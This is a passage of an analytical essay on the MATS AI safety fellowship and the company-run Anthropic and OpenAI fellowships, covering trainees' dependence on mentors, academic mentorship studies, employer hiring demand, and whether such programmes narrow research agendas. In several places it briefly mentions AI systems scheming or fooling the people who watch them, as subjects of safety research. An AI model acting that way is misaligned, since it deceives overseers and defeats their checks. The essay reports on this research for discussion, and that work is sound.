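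The separation between research managers and mentors has weakened since they began meeting regularly. Research managers also work for MATS, which decides on extensions. MATS doesn't specify what "supplementary information" it considers in those decisions, so a trainee can't tell from the published rules whether her manager's opinion counts. The promise that managers will share information with mentors only with her consent doesn't cover what managers may tell MATS.

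A research manager may also have limited power to help in a dispute. Kane compares MATS to a broker that has to use impressive mentors to attract impressive trainees, and vice versa. If so, MATS has a reason to avoid offending a famous mentor. It still has some leverage, because many more people want to mentor than it can accept.

### Trainees' own accounts

Kane's very favourable account is the clearest on practical dependence. He advises trainees who are new to the field not to look for jobs during the main programme, because earning a good reference from their mentor is a far better use of their time. When he started, he had no PhD, no formal research experience and no first-author paper at a leading conference. He thinks people with an established record gain less from a reference, so practical dependence is probably greatest among trainees without one.

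He also found support beyond his mentors. Calling himself a MATS fellow helped him make contacts, and he could send questions to well-known researchers on the programme's messaging system. These contacts make a trainee less dependent on one person, though perhaps more dependent on MATS. Some people in the spring 2024 extension wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option.

*My MATS Summer 2023 Experience* is an equally favourable account by a former machine-learning engineer in Ethan Perez's stream. Every organization where the engineer had applied for an alignment job had turned them down. At MATS, the engineer co-wrote their first research paper and stayed on the extension until the team submitted it in about March 2024. By the end, they had "a distilled model of Ethan's feedback" in their head and knew from it which experiments he was looking for, which is downloading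 in an almost literal sense. The engineer doesn't mention disagreeing with Perez about anything important, but that may be because the account is mainly about practical skills. They also credit another researcher, Miles Turpin, with teaching them what kinds of alignment research other people find interesting.

Kane describes a less deliberate kind of influence. He was struck by how hard many people around him worked, especially the Anthropic mentors, and called their state "war mode". He left with a much stronger feeling that AI as capable as people was coming and that things would go badly by default. One reader worried that people who spend too long in this state may struggle to judge whether their work is worth doing. Advice about deference is unlikely to help much here, because a trainee who picks up a mood may never notice a conclusion she ought to check.

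Complaints in these accounts are mild. Kane sometimes found it "a little soul-crushing" to learn at a weekly meeting that a full day's work had been doomed from the start, though he thought the feedback was excellent. Neither he nor the 2023 trainee describes a mentor taking an idea or withholding a reference. That is only weak evidence that such things are rare, because the more a trainee depends on her mentor's recommendation, the less likely she is to criticize him in public. A confidential survey of people who have already found their next job would be more informative.

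### Evidence from academic careers

Researchers who study academic science have much better data on what happens to people who stay close to their mentors. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) followed 37,157 mentors and protégés in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, who published almost 1.2 million papers between 1960 and 2017. Talented mentors attract talented students, so the researchers grouped mentors who were similar on 11 measures, including citations, field and number of students. One mentor in each group later won a scientific prize. Protégés who had trained with that mentor before the prize had about 2.1 times the other protégés' odds of winning one themselves.

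The study also found that protégés did better if they worked on different topics from their mentors and wrote a smaller share of their papers with them. Both patterns held for winning prizes, election to the US National Academy of Sciences and a combined measure of "superstardom". The size of the co-authorship effect is unclear because the paper's main table and text give different figures. If a protégé writes an extra 10% of her papers with her mentor, her odds of a prize are about 24% lower according to the table and 14% lower according to the text.

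These results don't prove that independence causes success. The matching made the mentors comparable, but not the protégés who stayed close and those who broke away. Unusually able people may be more willing to leave. Success could also reduce the share of papers that protégés write with their mentor, since someone who runs a large laboratory for 30 years will publish many papers without their mentor.

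Mentors may not value independence much. *"Cloning" in academe* (Blackburn, Chapman and Cameron, 1981), a study cited by Ma and colleagues, found that 62 highly productive mentors overwhelmingly named people with careers like their own as their most successful protégés. If AI safety mentors judge people the same way, trainees who break away from their mentors may get weaker references even if they do better work.

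Other evidence suggests that staying close to a mentor's research has benefits. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) studied 18,856 life scientists, mostly neuroscientists, who had trained under both a doctoral and a postdoctoral mentor. It measured how similar people's research was by comparing the wording of their abstracts, leaving out papers they had written together. Trainees were more likely to continue in academia if their two mentors worked on different things but the trainee's own research resembled that of both. These trainees seem to have benefited from combining ideas that few other people had put together.

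The two studies probably differ because they measured different kinds of success. Liénard and colleagues counted trainees as continuing in academia if they went on to train at least one student or postdoctoral researcher, which 60% had not done. Ma and colleagues looked at honours that very few scientists receive. Staying fairly close to a mentor may therefore help a trainee get a permanent job, while moving away may help her do exceptional work. Staying close during training and leaving later would not alone explain the difference, because Liénard and colleagues found that similarity to former mentors still predicted success when they included papers published after training.

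Learning from very different mentors also has risks. *A genealogical approach to academic success* (Wuestman, Frenken and Wanzenböck, 2020) examined over 95,000 scientists in mathematics and related parts of physics and chemistry. Having several doctoral supervisors helped, but having supervisors with diverse expertise made people more likely both to train many students later and to train none. A co-mentor with a similar agenda therefore gives a MATS trainee some practical security but few new ideas to combine. A second fellowship in another area provides more variety, but the results are less certain.

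In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied how leading scientists affect others in their fields. They compared publishing in the subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with publishing in the subfields of similar scientists who lived. After a scientist died, their collaborators published less in the subfield and other people published more. In an earlier version of the paper, the increase among non-collaborators averaged 8.6%. Many of the newcomers came from other fields, drew on different literature and wrote papers that were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

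Outsiders seem to have stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge the eminent scientists, who had not generally kept them out by controlling grants or journals. After a scientist died, fewer outsiders entered the field if the scientist's close collaborators could limit access to funding or publication. In AI safety, a famous mentor's trainees are insiders, so the study is most relevant to whether researchers outside the mentor's circle will challenge his agenda. The drop in collaborators' papers suggests that they had depended on the scientist who died, but they may have chosen to move to other subjects, and many were the scientist's peers rather than trainees.

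### Careers of decades and programmes of three months

Doctoral students usually work with their supervisors for years, while MATS trainees may have only 10 to 12 hours of scheduled meetings with their mentors before the program's extension. Trainees therefore have much less time to absorb a mentor's ideas and can more easily abandon them. However, even a short period could strongly influence some trainees because they are hearing the main arguments about AI risk for the first time, whereas many doctoral students have already studied their subject for years.

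Practical dependence may be greater after a short programme than after a doctorate. A new PhD usually has a long piece of independent work, examined by other academics, to show employers. A newcomer to AI safety may leave a fellowship with one unfinished paper and one person who can speak for her research. The extension gives her time to finish the paper. About three quarters of trainees in the spring 2024 extension published their work in some form, though 3 of the 18 people who answered a survey five months later were unemployed. MATS thought one cause was the difficulty of moving from a supervised programme to a job in industry.

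The numbers from academic science therefore shouldn't be applied to fellowships. Azoulay and colleagues warn against extending their results to fields where people collaborate differently, and AI safety depends far more than the life sciences on a few companies. The idea most likely to apply to fellowships is that a mentor's skill can be useful outside his own topics. Brian Uzzi, who co-wrote the 2020 study, told Kellogg Insight, his business school's magazine, that a protégé should use what she has learned from her mentor to break new ground. This fits MATS's advice to absorb a mentor's thinking without deferring to it, although nobody seems to have tested this in a fellowship.

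Any such test will take years, and MATS's first trainees joined only in late 2021. In Ma and colleagues' study, the protégés of future prizewinners had weaker records than the comparison group for about the first ten years after graduation, with 28 citations a year against 37, and overtook it only later.

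## How employers and company-run fellowships shape the training

A mentor's reference helps a trainee only because employers act on it. Employers' needs can therefore affect what she learns long before she applies for a job. MATS has asked employers which skills they are short of and adjusted its selection to match. Anthropic and OpenAI have started their own fellowships.

### What employers wanted in 2024

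In the winter and spring of 2024, MATS staff held 31 anonymous interviews, each lasting between 30 minutes and two hours, to find out what kinds of people AI safety organizations needed. yams, Jones and colleagues ("yams" is a username) published the results that May as *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*. They divided researchers into three types:

- Connectors form new ideas and link theory to experiments. They choose experiments on the basis of their own picture of the problem. Examples include Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger, MATS's first mentor.
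- Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. Ethan Perez is the main example, and Neel Nanda is another.
- Amplifiers know enough to do research but are at their best managing people and projects. Most organizations that train or recruit for the field, including MATS, employ mainly amplifiers.

Employers' preferences depended on their size and on who already supplied the ideas.

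| Employer or funder | First choice | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | A long backlog of experiments |
| Organizations with under 10 staff | Iterators | The founder already has an agenda |
| Organizations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Leaders can't manage everyone themselves |
| Funders of independent researchers | Iterators | They prefer work on established directions |
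| Universities | Iterators | Not specified, though they valued connectors more than companies did |

Hardly anyone wanted to hire a connector without a strong record. One interviewee complained that the field already had plenty of "idea guys" whose ideas weren't very good. In the comments on the post, a co-author recalled that many interviewees asked for something like 50 iterators, 10 amplifiers to manage them, and one or two connectors.

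The funders said they wanted more proposals on a few promising directions, and the authors gave MATS mentors' agendas as one example of these. A trainee who wants to break away from her mentor may therefore find it easier to get a grant for continuing her mentor's work than for starting her own.

Some growing organizations had also noticed that people with strong research vision tended to be worse at compromise. They preferred candidates with good social skills to those with firm opinions on strategy who "might not cooperate as readily with the current regime". It is reasonable to want this in a manager, but newcomers who hear about the preference have a reason to keep their disagreements to themselves.

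The interviewees were senior researchers, heads of organizations, funders, strategists, social scientists and policy experts. Ryan Kidd later said on the podcast Into AI Safety that MATS had surveyed 31 leaders or hiring managers at the major AI safety labs, a description that makes the group sound more uniform than it was. Yams and colleagues reported a "distilled consensus" without saying how many interviewees held each view.

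### From employers' answers to MATS's selection

MATS decided to favour iterators, because they were easier to identify, train and place in jobs, and to avoid selecting against amplifiers. For connectors, it wanted to act more like a residency than a bootcamp and put less weight on their short-term output.

The post's advice on spotting an iterator relied heavily on visible output. Under that advice, if two researchers have spent equally long in academia and done equally good work, the better iterator is the one with more papers or more contributions to shared code. If two applicants get the same mark on a coding test, it is the one who finished sooner. Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, reviewing the winter 2023–24 cohort, also planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. MATS has said that with only ten weeks for research, it is more reliable to choose people who are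 "90 percent of the way there" than to train even fast learners from scratch. Employers' demand therefore affects who gets in at least as much as it affects what mentors teach.

One commenter objected that asking organizations how many connectors they need is a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wants. A company that already has one will say it wants no more, even if the economy would benefit from more companies. MATS replied that it had deliberately said little about the needs of new organizations.

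Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a critic who favours theoretical work, made a broader version of the objection. He argued that newcomers would confuse what existing organizations want to hire for with what the world needs to align advanced AI. The two would be similar if researchers already knew how to turn effort into progress. If they don't, the field most needs people who will try other approaches, and few organizations advertise for them. MATS answered that it was describing the jobs and funding that existed, not those that ought to exist. Benson-Tilsen accepted that he had misread the phrase "talent needs", but his worry still applies because MATS then used the description to decide whom to admit.

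A member of Anthropic's interpretability team disputed the findings, saying that the team considered managers its most important hires at the time and that research engineers had made one of its main papers possible. A MATS author replied that each new manager makes room for five to ten more iterators, so a programme should still train many more iterators than managers.

### What had changed by late 2025

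John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He described the result as a synthesis of impressions and said he had too few governance interviews to say much about that side of the field.

Employers still preferred iterators but had become much choosier. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors well, so organizations looked for people who needed little supervision. The best evidence of this came from working with a candidate directly or hearing from a trusted colleague who had. Teichman thinks this is why fellowships have become hiring pipelines. They let an employer watch someone work for months before deciding whether to hire them.

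Employers' hiring needs put pressure on the design of the programmes. Some employers said that three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them screen four or five times as many people but leave less time for research. Employers also valued calibrated evaluations from researchers they knew. One recommendation was for mentors to rate each trainee's taste, speed, communication and independence on a standard form. This might be fairer than informal praise, but trainees who knew that their mentors would fill in the form might be even more careful to please them.

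Most of the technical organizations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work. Over two to five years, employers expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution. MATS has also moved closer to the critics of its 2024 post, and now says that training people to set agendas may be worth more to the field than training more people to work on existing ones.

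If these forecasts are right, a programme that selects for today's vacancies could prepare people for jobs that are about to become scarcer. But employers interviewed in 2024 disagreed in their forecasts, and when a reader asked how well the earlier findings had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked. Kidd told Into AI Safety that amplifiers were the "low hanging fruit" for people trying to build up the field, so MATS has not settled which type is most worth pursuing either.

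### The dispute between Kidd and Habryka

The sharpest public argument about employers' influence took place in November 2025 under Kidd's post *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), in which he complained that the field gives too much status to researchers and too little to people who start organizations. In a reply to a critic, Kidd mentioned that MATS's standards had risen with every cohort for four years.

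The critic, Oliver Habryka, runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organization behind the online forum LessWrong. He thought it obvious that the median trainee had been getting worse for several cohorts. He claimed that by the end of the programme, half of the trainees "couldn't really tell you why AI might be an existential risk at all". Kidd said this didn't match his experience. He pointed to rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements, and to the falling acceptance rate.

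Habryka attributed the better scores to employer demand. On this account, the employers with the most money want machine-learning researchers, so MATS attracts more applicants who want those jobs and takes on more mentors who are looking for machine-learning skill. Mentors then give higher ratings because MATS has become better at finding that skill, even if trainees have become worse at judging what matters. Like any hiring pipeline, Habryka argued, MATS produces "line-worker" talent because large organizations need more of it than leaders.

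Kidd agreed that a growing number of mentors care mainly about carrying out research, usually in machine learning, and not about knowledge of AI safety strategy. He called this "a feature, not a bug", and added that most of the technical mentors Habryka admires seem to want the same thing. They think people can learn strategy and taste on the job. Habryka agreed that people often can, but he was very pessimistic about recruiting trainees who don't already care deeply about the risk.

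None of Kidd's measures can settle this disagreement, because ratings, coding scores and placements should all improve whether employers' demand has changed what mentors want or trainees are better in every respect. Average ratings also rose only slightly and unevenly over the last four cohorts before summer 2026.

Habryka's figure of one half is based on his own conversations. Someone who took part in both the summer 2023 and summer 2025 cohorts thought it "sadly somewhat true" and had met trainees in 2025 who seemed never to have thought about extinction. But they also believed that most of the cohort was very concerned, and that heavily worried trainees had been a minority in 2023 too. In a poll during the 2025 programme, a significant minority said they had preordered Eliezer Yudkowsky's new book on the danger from AI. The poll is weak evidence, because someone can be worried about AI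 without buying a particular book.

The admissions data for summer 2026 are some evidence against Habryka's view, since applicants whose ranking of AI risks was close to the reference ordering did better.

MATS could test part of Habryka's claim by publishing each mentor's ratings of each cohort, with separate scores for knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission. If the same mentors gave lower scores for both over time but higher scores for technical skill, Habryka would probably be right. The halo effect would make the separate scores less distinct, but they would still be more informative than an overall average.

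Other explanations for a decline have little to do with employers. One commenter suggested that the first cohorts drew on people who had been interested in AI safety for years, and that MATS had used up this supply. Another guessed that early trainees were slightly weaker on average but varied more, so those cohorts produced more exceptional people. If a few researchers account for most of the field's progress, MATS could raise the average quality of its trainees and still have less influence.

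Kidd also thought that connectors' share of each cohort had fallen but their number had generally grown. Both could be true. MATS had 60 trainees in summer 2023 and 98 in summer 2025, so the number of connectors would have grown even if their share had dropped by a third. Kidd gave no counts, and Habryka doubts that the three types correspond to anything important.

### Whether concern about the risk matters

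A separate discussion of MATS's recruitment considered whether trainees need to worry about extinction at all. One participant argued that senior researchers now have more good ideas than they can carry out, and that alignment experiments have become technically harder. In this participant's view, mentors should be free to choose people motivated by curiosity or pride in their work, since they too can build excellent tools for safety research.

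The reply was that curiosity and pride could just as easily lead her to help build more powerful AI systems, which pays better. A short training programme has no control over its alumni, so its best way to influence what they do later is to choose people for their motives.

The first argument seems right about a single project, because the tool will work whatever its author believes. The second is stronger for a programme, whose value depends mostly on what trainees do in the years after they leave. The first participant partly conceded this, noting that a mentor may think only about finishing the current project and that MATS might want to correct for that.

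### Pressure to produce visible work

Another mentor in the November exchange, apparently Richard Ngo, cared less about whether trainees feared extinction than about whether they wanted to understand how intelligence works. Most projects at the latest poster session struck him as shallow, though he admitted that he had only skimmed them and that deep scientific work is hard to finish in three months.

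He blamed career incentives more than mentors. Even if a mentor wants a trainee to spend her time thinking, a project that outsiders can easily recognize will help her career more. His own counterexample was a 2017 internship under the researcher Owain Evans, when he mostly sat and thought for three months and produced only some blog posts. He has since tried selecting trainees who would be happy to work that way.

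His impression of the posters is weak evidence, but his claim about incentives has better support. The Cognitive Revolution, introducing its interview with Kidd, said that getting into MATS requires "for practical purposes" some tangible research output. The pressure therefore begins before admission and continues through the research plan, the symposium and the search for a job. One potential applicant with no coding skills wrote in the exchange that it was incredibly hard to find mentors who would make room for thinking and writing, because most seemed to want to test specific hypotheses.

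Visible work has advantages too. A trainee who spends ten weeks thinking may end up with a deep idea or a confused one, and a paper lets people outside her stream find any mistakes. It also gives her something besides her mentor's opinion to show an employer.

### The Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships

Company-run fellowships remove a step between training and hiring. Business Today reported in May 2026 that Anthropic was expanding its fellows programme and taking applications for cohorts starting in late September. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship*. The table compares both fellowships with MATS's autumn 2026 programme.

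| | Anthropic | OpenAI | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | Nearly 5 months | 10 weeks, then an optional extension |
| Mentors | Anthropic researchers | OpenAI staff | Researchers from many organizations |
| Pay | $3,850 a week in the US | A monthly stipend | $5,000 a month, plus housing, meals and travel |
| Computing | About $15,000 a month | Computing support and API credits | $8,000 a month |
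| Expected output | A paper or practical technical result | A paper, benchmark, dataset or similar | A report and a final presentation |

Anthropic pays its fellows in the United States about $16,700 a month, more than three times MATS's cash stipend. It pays £2,310 a week in Britain and 4,300 Canadian dollars a week in Canada.

Each company sets the broad subjects its fellows work on. Anthropic's safety fellows work on topics such as interpretability, AI welfare, and scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check. OpenAI's priorities include safety evaluation, privacy, the oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. It says it prefers empirically grounded, technically strong work, and it selects for research ability, technical judgement, and execution, which are largely the qualities of an iterator.

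Besides safety research, Anthropic's fellows programme has tracks in security, economics and policy, reinforcement learning, and machine-learning systems. The last two are for strong engineers who want to train, evaluate and debug large language models. These skills are useful for safety experiments, but a company also needs them to build its next model.

Anthropic's fellows mostly use open models and public interfaces, and OpenAI's fellows have no access to its internal systems. This makes their work easier to publish and easier for outsiders to repeat, but it also limits the fellowships as job training. Teichman's interviewees distinguished research from implementation, in which engineers build safety measures into a product without making it worse at other things. People can't learn implementation outside a company, and companies mostly fill those jobs from their existing engineering staff.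 A fellow is therefore better prepared for a research team than for the teams that decide how a finished model behaves.

### Who owns the agenda

MATS is independent of the companies, but its trainees don't necessarily have more say over what they study than company fellows do. MATS builds each stream around a shared research agenda, usually the mentor's, and some mentors work for the companies. Ethan Perez, for example, has mentored for MATS and is a potential mentor for Anthropic's fellows, so a trainee could do much the same project under him through either programme.

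The programs differ in their range of mentors. Anthropic's safety fellows all have mentors from one company, while a MATS applicant can choose a theorist or a critic of the companies. A MATS trainee's freedom still depends on the mentor. One MATS stream description, *Richard Ngo*, gives trainees a lot of freedom as long as they try to understand something interesting clearly. Another MATS page with the same title invites them to help build Ngo's own theory of how agents form coalitions.

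An independent programme also makes it safer to reach a conclusion the company dislikes. If a fellow at a company-run fellowship finds that a safety method the company relies on doesn't work, her mentor may welcome the result, and companies have published many unflattering results about their own models. But if she concludes that the company should stop training new models, the people who would have to recommend her all work there. At MATS she could at least look for support from a research manager or a mentor elsewhere.

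There is also a strong case for the company fellowships, which offer generous pay, computing resources and supervision by people who know which problems arise in practice. In the two trainees' accounts that praised mentors' feedback most highly, the mentors worked at AI companies, although the trainees met them through MATS. Business Today reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's earlier fellows produced a paper or other public technical work. In one project, AI agents found weaknesses in blockchain contracts that reportedly put millions of dollars at risk. The 80% figure doesn't measure the quality of the work or show whether such carefully chosen people would have published anyway, but it is evidence that the fellowship is more than a recruitment exercise.

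Anthropic doesn't promise fellows a job, but between 25% and 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received an offer. A fellow who knows this may treat the four months as a long interview, even if nobody tells her to. OpenAI does not appear to have published a comparable figure.

### How many trainees join AI companies

No reliable public figure exists for the share of MATS trainees who join the large AI companies. The 2025 alumni survey gives a figure, but its totals look wrong. MATS also says that 75% of alumni work in alignment, transparency or security, but that figure combines company safety teams with universities and non-profits.

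MATS has better figures on the kind of work alumni do. In an earlier survey, 49% were working or interning on alignment or control and 1.4% on capabilities (making AI systems more powerful), a ratio of about 35 to 1. This leaves out the 29% who were doing alignment research independently. In a later online discussion, someone writing for MATS, apparently Kidd, gave a ratio of 8 to 1 from its long-term career data. If everyone in that comparison has one job, about 11% work on capabilities. The ratios may cover different people and use different definitions, so they aren't proof that more alumni are moving into capabilities, but MATS should explain the gap.

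The same person guessed that training one typical safety researcher would make up for as many as 100 new capabilities researchers, or perhaps ten. On either guess, eight safety jobs for every capabilities job is far better than breaking even. This conclusion depends on which jobs count as safety work, which critics dispute more than the arithmetic. One argued that methods for making today's models behave well may help companies build stronger models faster but fail to work on those models. If so, some of the eight safety jobs should be counted as capabilities jobs.

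Habryka doubted that safety researchers at the companies had achieved much. He thought that a Chinese model, Kimi K2, was about as well aligned as Anthropic's, and that working for a company had pressured many people to understate the risks. Kidd disagreed and wanted more safety staff at both companies. He also warned that AI companies were growing two- or threefold each year while the number of safety researchers grew by only about 25%. At those rates, the safety field would roughly double in three years, while even companies that only doubled each year would become eight times larger.

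Another participant defended ordinary safety work at the companies, arguing that better-behaved models lie less and are easier to monitor. Researchers would then have more chances to catch early signs of scheming and more time to use AI systems for safety research. The participant thought this argument was strongest if AI progress is fairly slow.

Influence inside a company also depends on rank. In a debate about OpenAI, one person argued that the fewer safety-minded people want to work there, the more useful each one would be. Another replied that junior employees can change almost nothing, while their presence helps the company look responsible. A former MATS trainee in her first research job is more likely to be in the situation the second person described.

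People who value this work may still ask who should pay for the training. One commenter pointed out that money for AI safety is scarce and asked why donors should spend it helping some of the richest companies in the world recruit. That objection doesn't apply to the Anthropic and OpenAI fellowships, because the companies pay for them.

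## Whether the programmes make research agendas more alike

People who worry that fellowships homogenize AI safety research often conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: trainees come to resemble their mentors, the mentors resemble one another, and the whole field is narrowing.

Trainees can copy their mentors without making the field less varied. If ten mentors have ten different agendas, and each takes four trainees who copy their mentor perfectly, the 40 trainees are spread equally across the ten agendas and the field is as varied as before. If the programme adds a mentor with an eleventh agenda the following year, the field becomes more varied, even though no trainee has had an original idea. But if all 40 trainees abandon their mentors' agendas for the same fashionable topic, the field narrows, even though none of them resembles their mentor.

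Trainees' research agendas probably resemble their mentors', since trainees choose the stream, mentors choose the trainees, and the two usually agree on the project together. Whether the other two claims are true depends more on which mentors a programme accepts, how many places each mentor gets, and what trainees do after they leave.

### The 2023 open letter

*An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers* (2023) asked MATS, formerly SERI MATS, to teach philosophy of science directly. The letter argued that alignment has no agreed set of problems and methods, so researchers who work alone must judge for themselves which theories and methods to trust, and they need philosophy of science to do that well. University students absorb some of it from their supervisors over several years, while MATS trainees have only months. The letter-writer thought even the university route was unreliable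 because it depends so much on the supervisor. Of the seminars given to the previous MATS cohort, the letter-writer found that only a debate about investment in interpretability and a session on technical writing came close to covering the subject.

The letter also complained that newcomers crowded into whatever research was popular at the time. They took machine-learning courses, studied the alignment of large language models, and did interpretability by hand without a theory to test, even though AI companies might soon use language models to help design quite different systems.

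Several people disagreed. One thought solving alignment for today's models would be excellent practice for whatever came next. Another said many trainees took projects from Neel Nanda's list of open problems mainly to build their skills. Students in older sciences also spend years on toy problems that no serious researcher would work on. The need for practice is a good defence of similar projects during training, but a weaker one if a trainee's practice project gets her a job and she stays with the topic.

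Ryan Kidd replied that MATS already taught originality alongside breadth and depth. It had run workshops on breaking down problems and finding a research strategy, and it planned more for summer 2023. Mentors had the final say over the projects they offered, and the general seminars were optional. He added that MATS did not endorse "maximizing originality".

The letter-writer didn't either. They thought the field needed only about five to seven conceptual approaches to alignment, or perhaps fewer. In their view, each sound approach captures part of the complexity of human values, and more than three or four together would capture nearly all of it, so most researchers should improve existing approaches. Kidd, the organizer, wanted more variety in agendas than his critic did, and thought there was some chance that the field would need a radically new approach.

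Teaching everyone the same philosophy of science could also make research agendas more alike, because trainees might all learn to argue in the same way, or less alike, because they might become better at finding faults in their mentors' agendas.

The researcher Simon Lermen makes nearly the opposite complaint. He wrote that MATS "doesn't seem to have a real research direction" and suggested that a strong researcher in charge might help. That might well improve the average project, but it would almost certainly make the mentors more alike.

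### Wentworth's selection argument

In December 2024, John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that the field selects people who work on tractable problems, whether or not those problems matter most.

In his main example, two newcomers join MATS or a similar programme. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when it could fool the people and instruments watching it. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a person can judge their claims more easily. After a few months, Alice realizes that she is getting nowhere and moves into governance. Bob has some small but tangible results, so he carries on and funders keep paying him. Results are easier to measure than their effect on humanity's survival. If this happens to enough people, most of the field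 ends up working on whatever yields results.

Wentworth added two other mechanisms. First, an AI company that wants to keep building AI will tend to adopt the views of whichever safety thinker makes that look acceptable. Second, individual newcomers flinch from the hard parts of problems. His third character, Carol, glimpses the hard part of a problem, doesn't see where to start, and returns to an easier part. She never has to justify the change because the people around her treat her work as useful.

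Alice and Bob's story is an example of selection after entry, the company's choice is a form of demand, and Carol's friends are socializing her. Only Carol's case depends much on the people around her in a fellowship. Alice and Bob could have had identical mentors and seminars.

Wentworth assumed that most alignment research avoids the hard problems, and linked to other essays for the evidence. He acknowledged that, under his selection model, the easy problems might be the right ones. The model therefore predicts that researchers will cluster around tractable work, but doesn't show whether that is a mistake.

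A later reviewer of the essay described much of the behaviour as "correct prioritization by tractability". Even an extremely important problem may be a poor use of a researcher's year if she can't make progress on it. The reviewer also cited the researcher Leo Gao's observation that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. A second reviewer found the description of flinching insightful but questioned whether alignment should be a field aimed at solving one given problem. This reviewer thought people with good taste can do great work by following their curiosity.

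Wentworth blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thought brought in ordinary science undergraduates. He wanted people with roughly the technical ability of a postdoctoral physicist, in a community mostly separate from the existing field. The first reviewer said he was wrong about the technical background of MATS trainees. MATS reported that 28% of its winter 2023–24 trainees had a PhD or were studying for one. That is well above the level Wentworth described, but it doesn't show how many could do the kind of theory he values.

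Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had helped organize ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth's essay praised as an exception. He too thinks that mathematical research on alignment is neglected and possibly crucial, but he objected to dismissing everything else. He argued that in many possible futures, theory comes too late or fails, while more practical methods work. Practical research can also achieve things that theory can't. For example, a demonstration of an AI system behaving dangerously may influence policy more than a long conceptual essay.

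One person replied that, whatever the value of practical research, the next researcher would add more in theory because far fewer people work on it. They also argued that a field dominated by practical work might find it increasingly hard to attract people and money to anything else. Gietelink Oldenziel's view is compatible with this, since he also considers theory neglected. He later joined the advisors who rated prospective mentors for MATS's summer 2025 cohort.

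MATS could test the selection model with its own records. If Wentworth is right, trainees who start in theory should leave it more often than equally able trainees leave empirical work, and theory trainees with few results after a year should leave most often.

### Monoculture in academic writing

Academic critics worry more about shared assumptions that nobody checks than about the number of agendas. People who have the same training, funders and friends may find the same claims plausible. They then have little reason to challenge one another's results, so errors go uncorrected.

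*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* offers early evidence from a pilot study of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim. With so few papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as about 28%. Only one person coded the papers, and a study of at least 30 is under way.

In the same pilot, all four papers on robustness or red-teaming reported worst-case results, while none of the six on interpretability or on training models with human feedback did. Subfields therefore seem to have different standards of evidence, which is a reason to doubt that the field has a single research culture. Part of the difference is to be expected, though, because red-teaming is a search for the worst case.

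A narrower worry is about research on scheming, where an AI system secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared this work with the ape language research of the 1970s, whose researchers read too much into what the animals did. They pointed out that a small, tight-knit group of authors had written most of the papers that report scheming. Any new field has few authors, but a fellowship that trains newcomers under those authors could add many papers without adding an independent point of view.

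*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that research gathers in a few clusters because researchers and funders know one another and live in the same few places. Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a neural network's internal mechanisms. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to Anthropic's leaders and like-minded grantmakers. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a more mundane explanation in 2024, which was that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

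The Transformer article relies on interviews and examples and doesn't count agendas. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which has also supported MATS and many other organizations in the field. Shared funding makes it plausible that mentors are alike, but funders who want variety could also pay for it.

In the week the article appeared, Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its mechanistic interpretability work. Researchers can crowd into one topic and then leave it together, so a field may look narrow in any given year even though its agendas change a lot over a decade.

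### The case for a varied portfolio

MATS responds to these criticisms by saying that it builds a "diverse portfolio of research bets", so that some agendas may succeed if others prove useless. A mentor's value therefore depends on who the other mentors in the cohort are. When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered whether an agenda might lead to a new paradigm and whether the mentor could already recruit students through a university.

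The argument is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose five agendas each have a 10% chance of solving a crucial safety problem. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If all five agendas depend on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, the probability that any succeeds is 10%. Moving everyone to a single agenda would make sense if the extra people raised its chance of success above 41%, which seems unlikely unless the research depends heavily on scale.

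Spreading researchers across several agendas can also make success less likely. If each of five agendas needs a large team, and dividing the researchers cuts each agenda's chance of success to 2%, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10%. The 2023 letter-writer and MATS disagree partly about where the field is between these extremes.

They also disagree about how agendas combine. In the calculation, any one of them would be enough. The letter-writer thinks several approaches have to work at once, each covering part of the problem. If so, a neglected agenda can be essential even if it could never succeed alone, but there is little reason to add more agendas once the existing ones cover the problem. Kidd also sees some agendas as complementary. For example, better interpretability could help AI systems audit other AI systems.

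The hardest assumption to check is that research agendas succeed or fail independently. Interpretability, evaluations and control use different methods, but researchers in all three study today's language models and hope that the results will apply to more powerful systems. If future systems work very differently, much of this research could fail at once. One way to put Wentworth's complaint is that a programme could have many tracks that all depend on the same bet.

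### Measuring variety

A simple way to measure variety is the effective number of tracks:

effective number = 1 / Σ*p*²

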